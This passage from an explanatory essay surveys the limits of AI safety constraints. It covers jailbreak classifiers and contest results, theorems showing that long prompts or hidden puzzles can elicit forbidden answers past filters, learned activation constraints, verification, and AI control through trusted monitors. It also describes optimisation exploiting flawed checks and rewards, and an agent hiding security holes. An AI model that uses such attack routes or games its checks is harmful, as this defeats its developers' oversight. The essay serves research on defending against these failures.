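In a public contest the next month, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal attack, a single method that worked on every level. The contest was a much harder test than measuring the average over 10,000 attacks, because participants could learn from each failure.

Its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, was released in January 2026 and evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. To save computation, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and increased computation by about 1 percent, compared with 900 percent for SmoothLLM with ten copies.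 In over 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

Over a billion exchanges, cutting the refusal rate from 0.38 to 0.05 percent would reduce refusals from 3.8 million to 500,000. Based on these results, filters are the most practical way to enforce a broad rule at present. But the results come from a finite number of attempts by particular attackers, and they cover a narrower range of harms than "serious harm" does.

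### Is there always a prompt that works?

Yotam Wolf and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that training which makes bad behaviour unlikely, without removing it, leaves prompts that bring it out. They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component with a small weight α. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s the odds in favour of the bad component are

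α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

An attacker can choose sentences that are more likely under the bad component, P₋. If each sentence multiplies the odds of that component by e^β, the two components become equally likely after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. If α is one in a billion and β = 1, this takes 21 sentences, and 26 bring the bad component's share to 99 percent. Reducing α by another factor of 1,000 adds only seven sentences. Training that only makes bad behaviour rarer on ordinary prompts therefore gives little protection against an attacker's long prompts.

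The theorem depends on β staying above zero throughout the prompt. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but it may have no component that becomes steadily more likely under such a prompt and then behaves badly. For example, safety training could teach a model to refuse more firmly after a long series of suspicious sentences. If β were only 0.001, the attack would also need about 21,000 sentences, which may not fit within the model's input limit. The argument covers only the model itself, so it doesn't apply to a system with a separate filter that blocks the forbidden answers.

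Filters also have theoretical limits. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Roughly, an attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter lacks the computing power to solve. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally intractable.

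This result shows that such models and prompts exist, not that attackers can easily find them for a given system. It also concerns filters outside the model. A classifier that reads the model's activations, as the 2026 system does, uses the model's own computation and may detect what the model has decoded. Neither theorem rules out a safe system, but both give reasons not to rely on refusal training alone or on a small external prompt filter alone.

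### What safety training costs

Safety training can make a model worse at unrelated tasks, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss for several methods on two models that already had some safety training. The table gives part of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. NSPO is the paper's new method, and W-DOOR and BFPO are two earlier methods that balance safety against usefulness.

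| Further training | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Mathematics (MATH) | Instruction following (AlpacaEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 74.8% | 94.4% | 71.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 44.6% | 57.0% | 70.8% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 37.2% | 76.0% | 70.3% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 74.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 75.1% | 94.3% | 71.7% |

W-DOOR and NSPO produced equally few harmful answers, but W-DOOR halved the model's mathematics score and NSPO did not lower it. Most of W-DOOR's loss was therefore not needed to reach that level of safety. Safe RLHF made this model less capable and less safe, although it had greatly improved Alpaca, which started with no safety training. Niu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and more careful tuning might have improved those methods' results.

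NSPO restricts the directions in which safety training may change the model. Within a layer, a matrix W multiplies an input vector to produce an output. Let the columns of K be the inputs to that layer when the model reads a sample of general text. If a change Δ to the weights satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK,

so the layer's outputs on that text stay the same. If this holds in every layer, the whole model responds to the sample exactly as before.

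Suppose a layer has two-dimensional inputs, general text always produces multiples of (1, 0), and harmful requests produce (1, 1). Training can then freely change the weights that multiply the second component. This alters the response to harmful requests but not to general text.

Before training, Niu and colleagues collected such inputs from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. At each training step, they used a projection to remove the part of the safety gradient that would affect the directions these examples use. A step along the remaining gradient still improves the safety objective if the step is small enough and the projection has not removed the whole gradient. The projection added about 5 percent to the time per step for Llama-3-8B. It replaced the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In their tests, that penalty protected general ability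 but made the model less safe.

The protection is only approximate, because real inputs use every direction at least slightly and the method has to ignore the least-used ones. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved general ability better but reduced safety, because it left fewer directions free. If harmful and harmless requests produce similar inputs in every layer, no projection can separate them.

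The losses were larger for Llama-3-8B, whose score for instruction following fell by 2.9 points. None of the seven general tests measures refusals of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. A model could refuse many such questions without losing points in mathematics.

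## Which safety requirements can be written as constraints?

Writing a safety requirement as a robust constraint requires specifying a constraint function g and an uncertainty set U. A system proved to satisfy the constraint can still be dangerous if either is wrong. It may cause harm that g permits, or, if U is too small, cause harm in circumstances the proof doesn't cover.

### Outputs, meanings and consequences

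How hard g is to write depends mainly on what an observer needs to know to recognise a violation. Sometimes the output is enough. For example, a short program can check whether the aircraft controller's command exceeds 15 degrees or whether the coding agent has called the deletion tool.

"Do not help with serious harm" requires judging what a text means. The same dangerous instructions may appear in plain words, in code or as dialogue in a story, and a person or a trained model has to recognise them in each form. Even a perfect understanding of the text may not be enough, because the harm also depends on the reader.

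The two simpler rules also raise questions about consequences once we ask what they are for. A company that bans the deletion tool wants to protect its customers' data. An agent could obey the ban and still destroy the data by running a script, overwriting every record with blanks, or writing a faulty update that a colleague installs a week later. That update's text may look nothing like a deletion.

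| Requirement | What reveals a violation | What the uncertainty set contains |
|---|---|---|
| Commands stay within 15 degrees | The command | Instrument readings |
| The agent never calls the deletion tool | The tool call | Texts the agent reads |
| The model never gives instructions for a serious crime | The meaning of the answer | Texts the model reads |
| The agent never causes the loss of customers' data | The state of the data afterwards | Texts, and ways the company's systems might behave |

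Rules about outputs often come from an earlier analysis of consequences. Aircraft engineers can derive a limit such as 15 degrees from equations of motion and flight tests, and a computer then only has to check the limit. Such a limit is a safe approximation in the sense used earlier. Similarly, the company could give the agent read-only access to the database. That would stop scripts and overwriting as well as the deletion tool, but it would not stop the faulty update, and it would prevent useful work that changes the data.

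### Rules about several responses

The function g(x, π(x)) takes one input and one response, but some requirements depend on more than that. Suppose a lending model must treat two applicants alike if they differ only in their names. No single decision violates this rule, but the designer can still write it as a robust constraint by letting U consist of pairs of applications that differ only in the name, with g measuring the difference between the two decisions. Similarly, to catch harm that a user spreads over several conversations, g has to take all of them as input, and someone has to work out which conversations belong together.

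No finite record can show that an agent has violated the requirement "The agent must eventually hand back control", because the agent might still do so later. Adding a deadline solves this problem, but somebody has to choose the deadline.

TLA+ is a language for describing and checking software designs, with operators for "always" and "eventually". Wayne (2026), who has long taught and promoted it, rejects the claim that such tools will solve the problems of AI-written software. He argues in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that people need a property before they can verify it, and that TLA+ cannot express every property. For example, a formula that is true or false of a single run cannot limit how often failures occur across many runs.

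### Consequences need a model of the world

To write a constraint on consequences, a designer needs a way to predict them. The speed example used u·v as the stopping distance, which made v = 5 the highest safe speed. Suppose the true distance is u·v + k·v², where k is somewhere between 0 and 0.1. At v = 5, the vehicle may then need 12.5 metres to stop instead of 10. The original proof was correct, but it covered only k = 0. If the designer adds k to the uncertainty set, the condition becomes 2v + 0.1v² ≤ 10, and the highest safe speed falls to 4.14.

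In general, let W be a set of world models, each of which predicts the probability of harm after any response. The requirement is

P_w(harm | x, π(x)) ≤ ε for every x in U and every w in W.

This is a robust constraint over pairs (x, w), in which the policy observes x but not w. The policy must therefore satisfy the constraint under every model in W at once, so enlarging W can lower the best achievable reward but never raise it. If W includes a world in which every action is disastrous, no policy satisfies the constraint. Designers therefore have to leave some conceivable worlds out of W, and the guarantee does not cover those worlds.

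### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes building AI systems around three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Here, the world model is W, the specification is g, and the proof is the certificate.

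One argument for this approach is that a proof covers circumstances nobody thought to test. Another is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI system could design a controller and write the proof, and a small trusted program could check the proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that such a checker is harder for an AI to game during training than a set of tests, since the AI has to prove correctness in all cases.

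ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, supports this idea through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let a system act only after verification. Successful examples were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should always operate this way.

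The programme has since changed course. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning, because general AI models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. Ammann, the new director, adds in the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The money has gone into open-source tools for modelling and proof, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. In December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team would then attack the software. The programme ends in late 2027.

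Current methods suit cybersecurity because a world model for software consists largely of the rules of a programming language or processor, which people wrote and can state exactly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. But a guarantee for a power grid also needs a model of weather, equipment and demand, and writing proofs faster does not produce one.

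Specifications for physical systems also involve choices that mathematics cannot settle. Ammann suggests, for example, limiting how much a system may increase the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Suppose a grid has a 3 percent chance of a blackout if its controller does nothing, and no policy can lower this to 1 percent. A flat limit of 1 percent is then impossible to meet, but a limit on the increase is not. However, a controller could meet the second limit while allowing blackouts it could easily have prevented. Ammann therefore includes research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

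### What a proof leaves unproved

On October 5, 1960, an American radar station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising Moon. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used the incident to argue that proving the station's software correct would not have helped, since a proof shows only that a program matches its specification. *The Moonrise Problem* adds that engineers who forget the Moon when writing a program will probably also forget it when writing the specification.

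In that case the omission was in the uncertainty set. The constraint function can also be wrong. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification for every list, including 5, 3, 7.

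Vempaty and colleagues measured how often such gaps occur when AI writes verified code. They first reproduced an existing method in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes programs in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no "postcondition", a statement of what the result must satisfy on every permitted input. Their proofs covered properties such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether its answers are correct.

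Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, which always ties the proof to a separately written specification. Between 11 and 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, though they acknowledge that the failures could have causes other than a faulty specification. These programs were short exercises with clear right answers, so specifications for "serious harm" are likely to have more gaps.

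Supporters of formal methods have several replies. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) accepts that a proof depends on a property, a model and assumptions, but argues that these limits give the proof a definite meaning because other people can inspect them, unlike the unstated assumptions behind a general impression that a system is safe. Vempaty and colleagues recommend testing the specification itself by checking that it rejects outputs known to be wrong, which would have exposed the faulty rule for the largest number. As AI takes over the writing of proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend more and more on specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools that help people find hidden errors in them.

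*The Moonrise Problem* suggests a more ambitious solution. A future AI model that predicts real-world data well even in unfamiliar conditions would probably have an internal variable that tracks whether a nuclear attack has begun. If mathematicians could prove that any good predictor, including a human brain, must represent this fact in much the same way, a warning system could read that variable instead of relying on a specification that engineers wrote. The essay does not offer such a proof. It also notes that human concepts can stop fitting the world, as "car" and "truck" would if manufacturers began selling every kind of vehicle in between.

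### Learned constraint functions

Researchers already learn constraint functions from examples, without proofs of this kind. Dai et al. and Pandit et al. used harm scores that are learned functions of a model's text. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, instead learned limits on a model's internal activations.

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long vector of numbers. Chen and colleagues take the vector h from one layer and use a small network to turn it into features f. They then learn K linear limits,

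φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k for k = 1, …, K.

The features that satisfy every limit form a polytope, a region with flat sides, so they call the method the Safety Polytope, or SaP. It learns from texts that carry only the label "safe" or "unsafe". Apart from terms that keep the numbers small, the loss for a safe text is

Σ max(0, κ + φ_k·f − ξ_k), summed over k,

which is zero only if the text satisfies every limit with a margin of κ. For an unsafe text, the loss is zero only if the text breaks one selected limit by at least κ. Some limits came to specialise without any further labels. One responded mainly to descriptions of kidnapping and another to bullying.

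Before the model generates each token, SaP checks whether the features break any limits. If they do, SaP searches for the smallest change to h that satisfies all the limits, and the model continues from the changed vector. Chen and colleagues trained SaP on examples from the three most effective attacks on each model, then tested it on nine kinds of attack.

| Model | Attack success without SaP | Attack success with SaP |
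|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. But under many of the attacks, SaP made Ministral-8B produce incoherent text, so some of its improvement may come from broken answers instead of safe ones. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no theory to provide formal guarantees.

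*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) describes a method that learns a constraint function from examples of good and bad behaviour. In the test, an agent had to reach the far corner of a five-by-five grid without entering a dangerous square. It read descriptions of the grid such as "You are in room (2, 3)". The method learned from both safe and unsafe routes to estimate the probability that each move would break the rule. The table gives the results for agents based on DistilBERT, a small language model.

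| Constraint function | Reached the goal safely | Entries into danger per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 1.34 |
| Written by hand | 90% | 0.08 |
| Learned | 20% | 0 |

The learned function prevented every violation, but the agent seldom reached its goal. The spread of the results implies that it always succeeded in two of the ten trials and never in the other eight. An agent that wanders around a safe corner satisfies the constraint, so a violation rate means little without a measure of usefulness. The grid also doesn't require a learned rule, because a program can list the dangerous squares. Learned functions matter most for rules about meaning, where there is no correct handwritten version to compare them with.

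### How optimisation finds errors

Any constraint function g for a broad rule will misjudge some responses, and a system that searches for the best permitted response will tend to find the ones g wrongly accepts. Suppose a request has many possible unsafe answers, all more useful to the user than any safe one, and g wrongly accepts 1 percent of them, independently. If the system considers N unsafe answers and picks the most useful answer that g accepts, it returns an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.99^N. This is 1 percent for one candidate, 10 percent for ten, 63 percent for 100 and over 99.99 percent for 1,000.

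The same thing happens when g is a continuous score. The learned function is ĝ = g + e, where g is the true function and e is the error. The best permitted response often meets the limit exactly, so ĝ = 0 and g = −e. If ĝ underestimates the harm there, e is negative and the response exceeds the true limit by |e|. The optimiser is also more likely to choose responses whose harm ĝ underestimates, because the looser constraint makes more reward available.

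The Lagrange multiplier λ measures the incentive to exploit errors in a constraint. Underestimating the constrained quantity by a small amount s allows about λ·s in extra reward, so training is most likely to exploit errors in constraints with large multipliers, such as a ban on answering dangerous requests that would bring high reward.

Learned rewards fail in the same way. Chua and colleagues note that a reward model may give high scores for tone, formality or length instead of the qualities people had in mind. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judgement and smaller ones as imperfect copies. When they chose the best of many answers according to a copy, the "true" score approximately followed

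d·(α − β·d),

where α and β are positive constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The true score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, even as the copy's score keeps rising.

Under a constraint, once ĝ is at or below zero, lowering it further does not improve the training objective, so training does not push the model toward the answers whose harm ĝ underestimates most. This is an advantage over a learned reward, but a penalty with no cut-off at zero lacks it.

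The experiments of Chen and colleagues suggest that a function's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well it holds up under optimisation. Chen and colleagues also trained a standard neural network to tell safe text from unsafe text. For Llama2-7B, the network was right 97.3 percent of the time and the polytope 91.2 percent, yet the network gave a weaker defence when it was used to guide changes to the activations. Chen and colleagues credit the polytope's geometry. A related explanation is that searching for the smallest change that a function classifies as safe is itself an optimisation, and resembles the search for a slightly altered image that fools a classifier.

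### Safety margins

One remedy is to demand more than the requirement does, by replacing ĝ ≤ 0 with ĝ ≤ −m. If the error e is never larger than m in either direction, then

g = ĝ − e ≤ −m + m = 0,

so every accepted response is safe. This amounts to a robust constraint in which g itself is uncertain. For small m, the margin costs about λ·m in reward. In the speed example, a margin of one metre lowers the speed from 5 to 4.5.

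The margin needed depends on how large the rare errors are. If the errors on N candidates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the largest is typically near σ√(2 ln N). That is 3.7σ for a thousand candidates and 6.4σ for a billion, so a modest margin would be enough even for an extensive search. If the probability of an error above m instead falls only as (σ/m)², the largest error is around σ√N, which is 32σ for a thousand candidates and about 32,000σ for a billion. Neural networks can do even worse when a search follows their gradients, as the attacks on ordinary image classifiers showed.

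Chen and colleagues use the margin κ in training but not when they correct the model's activations. Training pushes both safe and unsafe examples at least κ away from the boundary, so few examples of either kind lie near it. The smallest acceptable correction ends on the boundary, which may contribute to the incoherent answers. Requiring φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k − κ would move the activations closer to those of known safe text, but the changes would be larger.

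Developers can also limit the search, for example by penalising distance from the original model or choosing among fewer answers. Or they can label the bad answers the search finds and retrain ĝ on them, just as the exchange method adds violated constraints to its list. Each round removes the errors found so far, but the next search may find others.

### Does every input matter?

Some alignment researchers think it is a mistake to require good behaviour on every conceivable input. They point out that people do not meet this standard. A skilled enough manipulator could probably persuade most of us to do something we would normally refuse. People still behave acceptably most of the time, partly because they do not seek out arguments that would corrupt them. Similarly, some prompts break chatbots, but users who are not searching for these prompts rarely come across them. These researchers think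 designers should build systems that avoid inputs likely to mislead them, rather than systems that search hard for whatever a fixed function accepts.

This argument is strongest when nobody else is searching, so it offers little reassurance about a public chatbot that attackers target. An agent that chooses which web pages to read has some control over its inputs, so it would need to recognise misleading ones. Current systems seldom have to do this, and there is little evidence about how well they would do it.

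A less radical proposal still requires the constraint to hold on every input but weakens the constraint function. It separates failures of competence from failures in which a system uses its abilities against the people it works for. A coding agent that produces nonsense when it reads a corrupted file has failed, but hiding a security hole in the code is far worse. If the constraint forbids only the second kind of failure, a system may satisfy it by a wide margin, which would make it easier to train the system and to prove that the constraint holds.

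The constraint function g would then be the verdict of a human or AI overseer on whether an output is catastrophic. Critics object that most verification methods must evaluate the specification quickly and very often, while careful human judgement is slow and expensive. Supporters answer that developers could train a slow but accurate model of the overseer and use it only during verification. But any errors in that model would become errors in g, and the proof would not reveal them.

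In a third approach, called AI control, developers assume that the model may misbehave and limit the harm it can do. For example, a weaker but more trusted model can examine each action and send the most suspicious ones to a person. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023.

For the coding agent, the company could keep backups that the agent cannot reach. Then no prompt can make the agent destroy the data permanently, whatever the network has learned. This guarantee covers every input, but it applies to the whole system and needs only a small world model, in which the backups work and the agent cannot reach them. It also permits the useful changes that read-only access would prevent. But a company cannot take back dangerous instructions once a user has read them, so preventing that harm still depends on judging what an answer means before releasing it.
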